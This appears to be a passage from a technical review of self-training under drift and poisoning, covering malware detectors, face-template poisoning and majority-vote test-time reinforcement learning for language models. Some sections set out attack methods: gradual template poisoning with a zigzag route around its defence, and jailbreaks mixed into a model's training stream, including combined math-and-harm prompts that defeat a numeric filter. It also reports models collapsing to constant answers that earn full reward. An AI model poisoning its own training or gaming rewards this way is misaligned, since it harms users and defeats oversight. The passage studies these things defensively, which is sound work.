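Another approach is to withhold uncertain verdicts until a person can check them. Transcendent, described in *Transcending Transcend*, compares each file with known examples of its predicted class and rejects the prediction if the file looks unusual for that class. Over four years, this raised the average F1 on the files whose predictions it accepted from 0.48 to 0.83 in one version. Selecting predictions by the model's own probabilities raised it only from 0.46 to 0.53, because the drifting model was often confident when it was wrong.

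The main versions of Transcendent rejected an average of about 26 files a day, which is within the estimated labelling capacity. But an attacker could fill the analysts' queue by submitting many unusual harmless files. The attacker could also try to make malware look typical of harmless software, so that neither this test nor a search for uncertain predictions would select it for labelling.

### LFreeDA and other alternatives

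Li and Bertino (2025), in *LFreeDA*, criticise ordinary self-training for using unlabelled files only after the labelling model has finished training. Their Windows detector instead trains the labelling network on old labelled files and new unlabelled ones together, after turning the bytes of each file into a small greyscale image. The network learns to classify the old files, while another part of the training discourages it from relying on features that reveal whether a file is old or new. A reconstruction task helps preserve other information about the new files.

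The network then labels the new files. A filter removes labels with low confidence and files that look unusual for their assigned class. Finally, a separate classifier trains on the old labels and the remaining pseudo-labels. The best version of this classifier uses the control-flow graph, a map of the order in which a program can run its instructions.

This avoids a chain in which one month's model labels the data for the next month's model. But it depends on last month's files having true labels by the next update. If those labels take several months to arrive, the operator must either use an older labelled set, which leaves more drift to account for, or reuse pseudo-labels, which brings back the chain.

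Li and Bertino tested LFreeDA on Windows files from March to December 2024. Between 27% and 50% of each month's malware families had not appeared the month before. Compared with a model that did not adapt, LFreeDA raised accuracy by up to 12.6% and F1 by up to 11.1%. It came within 4% in accuracy and 3.4% in F1 of models with true labels for the new data, and matched an earlier adaptation method that had 300 true labels. Across three datasets, the filter improved pseudo-label accuracy by 14% on average and kept more than 55% of the files. LFreeDA did less well when some classes had few examples, and worked best with at least 244 per class.

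*MADCAT* (Roh, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) updates a detector's internal representation with a self-supervised task on a small, balanced set of new files. The update does not use the detector's verdicts as targets, which should reduce the risk of self-poisoning. However, a system without true labels has to guess which files are malicious to balance the set, so wrong verdicts could still affect what it learns.

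### Natural drift and deliberate poisoning

Success against drift is only partial evidence of security. The data in these tests contains hostile changes, because real malware authors already try to evade detection, but they were not choosing files to exploit the update rules of MORPH or ADAPT. MORPH's tests cover natural drift and a restricted set of training families. Alam and colleagues state that they did not address poisoning in ADAPT and that a targeted attack could reinforce wrong predictions. DroidEvolver and LFreeDA were also tested on obfuscated programs, whose code hides its purpose, but these tests cover evasion rather than poisoning.

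*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies attacks on drift detectors. These attacks matter for self-training because systems like DroidEvolver use a drift test to decide which models can supply a label and which need updating.

The class thresholds also make some attacks easier than others. In the two-class model, a confidence of 0.97 for "harmless" requires a margin of 3.48 between the logits, while a confidence of 0.63 for "malware" requires only 0.53. The high threshold for harmless files makes it harder to plant malware labelled "harmless", but someone who wants the detector to block legitimate software can plant harmless programs that look slightly suspicious. Alam and colleagues defend the lower malware threshold on the grounds that developers of harmless apps have no reason to evade detection. That is true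 of ordinary developers, but a saboteur has a reason to make harmless apps resemble malware.

MORPH selects equal numbers of files from each class, which gives attackers another opportunity. If it selects 100 suspected malicious files in a month, it also selects only the 100 files it most confidently predicts are harmless, even if thousands of harmless files arrive. An attacker who can get 20 malicious files into that second group would supply a fifth of the "harmless" pseudo-labels. The original labelled files would still make up half of each training batch, which limits the damage, but they might not resemble the planted ones.

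### How a face template changes

A face recognition system usually converts a photograph into a list of numbers and compares it with a template, the stored representation of the user's face. It accepts the person if the two are close enough. Faces change with age, hairstyles and glasses, so some systems add accepted images to the template, using acceptance as a pseudo-label.

*Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) shows how an impostor can exploit a face recognition system that updates itself. He presents a series of altered faces that gradually bridge the gap between the user's face and his own. Each accepted face moves the template closer to him, until the system accepts his unaltered face. The system still accepts the real user, who may not notice the attack. This is the physical counterpart of Carlini's image bridge, except that the attacker must get each altered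 face past a live camera.

An invented example on a line shows how many steps this might take. The user's face is at 0, the attacker's is at 1.8, and the system accepts any face within 1 of the template. The template is the average of five stored images, all at 0. The attacker presents a face exactly 1 away from the current template each time:

| Accepted attack images | Template | Distance to attacker | Distance to user |
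|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 1.63 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 1.37 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 1.15 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

After seven images, the system accepts both the owner and the attacker. If the template started with 20 images, the attacker would need 26, because each new image would have less weight. Genuine logins also move the template back toward the owner's face, so an account that its owner rarely uses would be easier to take over.

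The update rule makes a large difference. If the system accepts any face within a distance of 1 of at least one stored image, adding one attack image at 0.9 is enough for it to accept an attacker at 1.8 as the user at 0. Adding genuine images later would not prevent this unless the system also deleted old images.

Lovisotto and colleagues assumed an attacker with no digital access to the sensor and no knowledge of the stored template or the acceptance threshold. When the attacker knew the recognition network, the attack succeeded in more than 70% of cases with fewer than ten injection attempts. The success rate fell to around 15% when the attacker had to prepare the faces on substitute networks. Keeping the network secret helped considerably, but even the lower rate is high for an attack that gives lasting access to an account.

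### Looking for movement in one direction

Their defence examines the direction in which updates move the template. An attacker has to keep moving it towards his own face, while ordinary changes in lighting, expression or pose should push it in various directions. One way to compare two updates d₁ and d₂ is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos = (d₁ · d₂) / (‖d₁‖ ‖d₂‖)

A value of 1 means both updates move the template in the same direction, 0 means their directions are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite. Some legitimate changes, such as a growing beard, might also alter each new image a little more in the same direction.

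Lovisotto and colleagues tested the defence against several such sources of variation in a user's appearance. It had equal error rates of 7–14%, meaning that it could be set to wrongly flag 7–14% of legitimate updates while missing the same share of malicious ones. They report that it detected more than 99% of attacks after two injected samples. The two results are roughly compatible, because if the defence missed 7–14% of malicious updates independently, it would miss two in a row in about 0.5–2% of attacks.

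False alarms could still make the defence difficult to use. With an equal error rate of 10% and one malicious update in every 1,000, it would flag about 100 legitimate updates for each malicious one. A system could ask for a passcode instead of locking the account, which would make these false alarms less disruptive.

An attacker who knows about the defence could try a zigzag path. If successive updates are at right angles and each is 45 degrees from the direct route, their cosine is 0, but each still moves the template 71% as far along that route as a direct step would. The attack would need about ten images instead of seven. A test over a longer series of updates could detect the overall movement, but it would give the attacker more time before raising an alarm.

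### The cost of a wrong update

A wrong update to a malware detector can affect everyone who uses it. If 10,000 new Android apps included 1,000 malicious ones, an XGBoost detector with its average error rates on APIGraph would miss 427 malicious apps and flag 87 harmless ones without updates. With ADAPT, it would miss 222 and flag 203, catching 205 more malicious apps but raising 116 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to a flagged app. Sending it to an analyst takes some labour, but blocking it automatically can harm a legitimate business and its customers.

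In face recognition, a poisoned template usually affects one account. The harm to that user can be severe, because the attacker has access until the template changes. A wrong update may instead make the system reject the real user, who can normally enter a passcode and register their face again.

A face template is also easier to repair than a malware detector. Registering the user's face again removes the planted images and creates a template that matches their current face. Restoring an earlier version of the detector removes the wrong updates, but also what it has since learned about new malware.

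A face recognition system can also get a true label when it needs one, by adding an image to the template only after the user enters a passcode. An attacker who doesn't know the passcode cannot change the template. A malware detector can similarly wait for an analyst or an automated test to label a file before training on it, but this brings back the delay that pseudo-labels were meant to avoid.

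## Language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

A language model can also learn from its own answers, by treating its most frequent answer to a question as correct. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model this way on the questions it is supposed to answer. Whoever sends the questions can therefore influence what the model learns, as with image classifiers that adapt at test time.

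### How a vote becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning gives a model a reward for each answer and makes the highly rewarded answers more likely. In mathematics the reward usually comes from comparing the final answer with a known solution. Zuo and colleagues replace the known solution with a majority-vote pseudo-label. For each question:

1. The model writes 64 solutions, with some randomness so that they differ.
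2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution.
3. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, even if fewer than half of the solutions give it.
4. A solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label, and 0 otherwise.
5. The model trains on 32 of the solutions.

The training rule compares each reward with the average for the same question. Suppose the right answer is 40, and out of ten solutions, four give 42, three give 40 and three give other numbers. The average reward is 0.4, so each solution with 42 counts for +0.6 and each of the rest for −0.4. Training therefore makes 42 more likely and 40 less likely. If all ten solutions agreed, every difference would be zero and the question would not affect the update.

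### Gains on mathematics

Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on four benchmarks and then tested it on the same questions. AIME and AMC are American school mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after training:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
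|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

The gains in mathematics are large, but AIME has only 30 questions, so the best result there is an increase from about four correct answers to twelve. The 7B model also improved on benchmarks it had not trained on. On MATH-500, its learning curve came close to that of a copy trained with the true answers.

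Some of the improvement probably came from better-formed answers rather than better mathematics. Before training, the 1.5B model solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of those of medium difficulty, which is hard to explain if difficulty was the main obstacle. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems, and its average response to them fell from 2,339 tokens (words or parts of words) to 624.

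Zuo and colleagues also asked why the method works on AIME, where the 7B model's first pseudo-labels were right only 37% of the time. They found that 92% of the individual rewards were still correct, an effect they call a "lucky hit". The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most differed from the pseudo-label, even when that label was wrong, and so rightly got no reward.

This figure overstates the quality of the signal. Suppose 17 of 100 solutions give the same wrong answer, five give the right one, and the other 78 give various other wrong answers. If the 17 win the vote, 78% of the rewards are correct, but training reinforces only a wrong answer and penalises each right solution as much as each of the 78 other wrong ones. If the model later gives that winning answer 90% of the time, at least 90% of the rewards are wrong.

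### Wrong majorities and sampling luck

A majority-vote pseudo-label can be wrong for two reasons. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates them for questions with two possible answers. Let ρ be the probability that a single sample is right, and m the number of samples.

- B is 1 if the model's more probable answer is wrong (ρ below one half), and 0 if it is right. They call this population-majority bias.
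- V is the probability that the vote among m samples picks the model's less probable answer by chance.

The probability U that the pseudo-label is wrong is then

U = B + (1 − 2B) · V

If the model favours the right answer, U equals V, and only bad luck produces a wrong label. If it favours the wrong answer, U equals 1 − V, and only luck produces a right one. Wang and colleagues bound the luck with a standard inequality for independent samples:

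V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

Take 65 samples, an odd number that rules out ties. If the model is right 40% of the time, V is at most exp(−1.3), or 0.27, so the majority is wrong with a probability of at least 0.73. If it is right 30% of the time, V is at most exp(−5.2), and the majority is wrong with a probability of at least 0.99. The bound is cautious, as the exact values for the first case show:

| Samples | Right 40% of the time: bound | Right 40% of the time: exact | Right 30% of the time: bound |
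|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 33 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 65 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 129 | 0.92 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |

When a model favours a wrong answer, taking more samples makes that answer more likely to win the majority vote. More samples help only when the model already favours the right answer. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time has a 0.95 probability of producing a correct label by majority vote over 65 samples.

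When there are more than two possible answers, a model that is right only 30% of the time still produces correct labels if every wrong answer is less common than the right one. But taking more samples only identifies the model's most common answer more reliably, whether or not that answer is right. Like checkers with correlated errors, the samples tend to repeat the same mistake.

A model can't tell from the training loop alone whether the majority answer is right or wrong. With two possible answers, a model that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 40% of the time both produce votes that split about 60 to 40. Wang and colleagues conclude that a wrong majority generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

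Training then widens the split. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out how fast. Let p be the probability of the most common answer, and let b be the weight of a penalty for departing from the model's previous behaviour. If training in each round ran to completion, the new probability would be

p · e^(1/b) / (p · e^(1/b) + 1 − p)

With b = 1, a wrong answer whose probability p starts at 0.60 reaches 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97 in three rounds. Real training moves only part of the way each round, but He and colleagues prove that p still approaches 1 if it keeps rising and the winning answer never changes. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also finds that this reward pushes the probability of the most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

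### A remedy for unstable votes

Wang and colleagues designed a method to correct for sampling luck. In each pair of solutions, it trains the model to prefer the one that matches the pseudo-label over the one that does not. For each question, it computes κ, the share of samples that give the most common answer, and sets a temperature T = 2κ. If the model already prefers the matching solution in a pair with probability ν, the method weights that pair in proportion to ν^(1/T).

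For example, a question might have two pairs, with ν at 0.8 and 0.5. If 90% of the samples agree, the weights are 0.56 and 0.44. If 30% agree, they are 0.69 and 0.31, which shifts weight towards the pair the model has less left to learn from. The upper limit on the size of the update is then about 11% lower, so the model changes less when the vote is narrow.

This does nothing about a wrong majority. A wrong answer with 90% agreement keeps almost its full influence, because the method treats agreement as a sign that the label is stable. A second component stores the solutions to a question once all the samples agree, and trains on them again if a later vote goes against them. This also protects an early unanimous answer even if it is wrong.

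Wang and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best of three rivals in 24 of 30 settings, across five models and six benchmarks. Those 24 comprise 18 wins, four ties and two settings in which every method collapsed. In the ablation on AMC with a 3B model, replacing the adjustable temperature with a constant one lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 42.0%, so the adjustment seems to help.

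In the same experiments, the original method, test-time reinforcement learning, collapsed in three of the 30 settings. In others it finished but left the model worse than before. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 39.5% to 10.9% on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at the end of training rather than at its peak, which is fairer because a user without true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

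In one collapsed run, Qwen2.5-1.5B started with 0.8% accuracy on AIME 2025, and nearly all its pseudo-labels were wrong. During training, the average agreement among its samples rose towards 100%, but the labels stayed wrong and accuracy fell to zero.

### Collapse in longer training

A model's majority answer can also become wrong on questions the model can solve. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for agreeing with its own majority vote on three collections of problems. On two of them, its best accuracy on separate test questions roughly matched that of training with true answers. On the third, DAPO (17,398 problems), accuracy at first matched that of training with true answers, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then fell steeply.

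The reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every question. As when FixMatch ran without true labels, training did not penalise the collapse, because a constant answer always earns the full reward.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a clearer example. After 846 training steps on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It did the same with a question about the top speed of a wheel. Both answers received the full reward because all the samples agreed. The model could evidently still do the science, so training had caused its samples to agree on the wrong answer.

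He and colleagues tried to prevent this by changing the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty for departing from the original model and the number of samples. Training eventually deteriorated under nearly every setting, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes over the data. The starting model made a large difference: the base Llama-3.1-8B failed within 40 steps and the base Qwen2.5-1.5B within 200. But for a Qwen model of the same size that had already learned from another model's worked solutions, more than 80% of the rewards stayed correct throughout the run, so the tests are not evidence that every model collapses.

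Rephrasing the questions may delay the problem. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the accuracy of ordinary majority votes fell sharply during training on a set of mathematics problems, while a version that also voted on rephrased questions stayed stable for all three models tested. Wang and colleagues found no such advantage when they tested Co-Reward, a competing method that also uses rephrased questions. It collapsed in three of 30 settings, as often as the original method.

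More dependable remedies use outside evidence. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training when accuracy on a small set of questions with known answers starts to fall. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to check the answers, so that a common answer can be rejected if it is wrong. A program can verify arithmetic, but there is often no comparable test for an answer in history or law.

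### Evidence that wrong votes do less harm

Zuo and colleagues found that training raised the 1.5B model's average accuracy on AMC to more than 20 percentage points above its initial majority-vote accuracy. This could not have happened if training only reinforced each question's first majority answer, so the model must have applied something it learned on one question to others.

He and colleagues tested this with 32 problems, chosen so that almost every initial majority vote was wrong. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels was right, but the model still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC. In other experiments, the model did not collapse when trained on 32 or 128 ordinary problems for 600 steps, but it did with 512 or more. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. Training on 32 problems moved its behaviour about half as far from the original as training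 on 512 did.

Training on a small set of questions does not always prevent collapse, however. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B both collapsed on AIME 2025, which has only 30 questions, under every majority-vote method they tried. The data-size tests by He and colleagues used a different model, Qwen3-1.7B, and the starting model may matter more than the number of questions.

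Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* how a model can learn from wrong votes. A training step adds up the changes computed from a whole batch of questions and applies the sum to shared parameters. In their measurements, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong label therefore has little effect on the model's answer to its own question, and wrong labels do serious damage only if many of them push the parameters in a similar direction.

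Think of each contribution as an arrow of length 1. If n arrows have an average pairwise cosine of r, their sum has the length

√(n · (1 + (n − 1) · r))

Suppose that the correct contributions have an r of 0.02 and that 30% of the labels add an error. The table compares the length of the summed errors with that of the summed correct signal:

| Batch | Unrelated errors (r = 0) | Errors with a shared direction (r = 0.04) |
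|---|---|---|
| 256 questions | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 2,560 questions | 0.08 | 0.43 |

A larger batch averages out unrelated errors but not shared ones, as happens with random and systematic label noise in image classifiers. Wilson and colleagues measured an r of about 0.007 to 0.022 for the true signal in a 4B model, and close to zero for the errors from majority votes. In five models, training with majority votes gave the same average direction as training with true answers, within the margin of error. In the first batch for the 4B model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

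They also deliberately flipped 30% of the true rewards. When they chose which rewards to flip at random, the update kept its direction, although by their formula it shrinks to 40% of its size. When they instead chose them by a single rule, targeting the longest correct and shortest incorrect solutions, the update lost its direction.

This is good evidence that the error rate alone predicts the damage poorly, but it comes from single updates. Over a full run, training with true answers still gave better results. Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to fail when errors reflect a widespread misconception, or when the model trains on the same questions repeatedly and its errors on them accumulate. Test-time training does repeat questions, and Zuo and colleagues went through the AIME questions 80 times. An attacker would choose inputs that all push the model in the same direction.

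### Harmful prompts in the training stream

Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when some of the inputs are jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. They used five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For every 100 AMC questions, they added 60 jailbreaks from one of three collections. Another model judged whether the responses to other jailbreaks from the same collection were harmful.

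They conclude that training amplifies whatever a model already tends to do. A model that mostly refuses becomes safer, and one that mostly complies becomes more harmful. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses before and after training. The last column comes from a separate test in which they added ordinary, harmless instructions instead and measured the responses to JailbreakV-28k:

| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama Artifacts | Harmless instructions |
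|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 27 → 5 | 41 → 3 | 74 → 0 | 27 → 38 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 22 → 10 | 36 → 2 | 82 → 94 | 22 → 25 |
| Llama 1B | 9 → 2 | 6 → 1 | 18 → 0 | 9 → 22 |
| Llama 3B | 5 → 1 | 35 → 16 | 8 → 0 | 4 → 20 |
| Llama 8B | 1 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 88 | 1 → 3 |

The results support only half of the claim. The rate of harmful responses fell in 13 of the 15 combinations with jailbreaks, stayed the same in one and rose in one, from 82% to 94%. Amplification predicts the results well for the 12 combinations in which the model initially refused most of the prompts. In the other three, the model initially complied with most of them, so amplification predicts a rise in harmful responses. The rate rose in only one of these, and for Qwen 0.5B it fell from 74% to 0%.

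Khattar and colleagues attribute the imbalance to how the program extracts answers, which is to take the last token of each response. Refusals tend to end in the same stock phrases, while harmful responses end in many different ways. Suppose that 48 of 64 responses comply, each with a different ending, and 16 refuse with the same one. The refusal wins with 16 votes, against one for each other answer, although three quarters of the responses were harmful. On this account, training amplifies the most common ending rather than the most common behaviour, which could explain the fall from 74% to 0%.

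They did not test this explanation thoroughly. In some early experiments, they gave every response without a number the same empty label, and the shift towards refusal became stronger. This might fit the explanation if harmful responses contain numbered steps more often than refusals do, but the pattern did not hold for every model and collection.

Training on harmless instructions raised the share of harmful responses in all five models. Khattar and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for following instructions makes it more willing to follow harmful ones too. Training on mathematics alone usually had little effect. An operator who screens the stream only for harmful prompts would therefore miss the inputs that most consistently made these models less safe.

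### The loss in mathematics

The added jailbreaks also cost the models accuracy on AMC, in per cent:

| Model | Before training | Mathematics only | With JailbreakV-28k | With WildJailbreak | With Llama Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 8.0 | 14.8 | 10.7 | 13.0 | 13.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 24.0 | 37.7 | 35.0 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| Llama 1B | 6.2 | 10.8 | 6.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3B | 22.0 | 31.5 | 18.1 | 20.5 | 21.7 |
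| Llama 8B | 6.5 | 14.0 | 9.0 | 6.2 | 0.0 |

In all 15 cases, accuracy was lower after training on mathematics and jailbreaks together than after training on mathematics alone. The Qwen models kept part of their gains, but the Llama models ended below their starting accuracy in eight of nine cases. The mixed runs lasted 350 steps instead of 250 to make up for the steps spent on jailbreaks, so a shortage of mathematics questions can explain little of the loss.

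The outputs in the training logs resemble those from the collapses described earlier. Llama 8B began many solutions with nearly the same words, and Llama 1B often gave 0 as the answer. An attacker who only wants to make the model less useful may therefore succeed even when the jailbreaks make the model refuse more often.

### Combined prompts and a simple filter

Khattar and colleagues also designed prompts that combine a harmful request with a mathematics question, so that rewarding the mathematics also reinforces compliance with the request. After training on these prompts, Llama 8B gave harmful responses to 45% of the JailbreakV-28k prompts, up from about 1%, and its AMC accuracy fell to 3.3%. Both Qwen models also gave more harmful responses.

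The attack depended on the choice of jailbreaks. When the harmful part came from a different collection, a Qwen model did not become more harmful, and Llama 8B became more harmful for only about 100 steps before returning to its original rate. AMC accuracy did not improve in either case. These experiments measured general changes in behaviour. They did not test whether an attacker can make the model give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question, as Carlini did with photographs.

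Khattar and colleagues tried a defence that gave no reward when the winning answer was not a number. With this defence, ordinary jailbreaks in the stream of Qwen 0.5B no longer affected its refusals or reduced its accuracy in mathematics. The defence failed against the combined prompts on both Qwen models, because the responses to those prompts end with a numerical answer and so pass the filter even though they contain harmful text.
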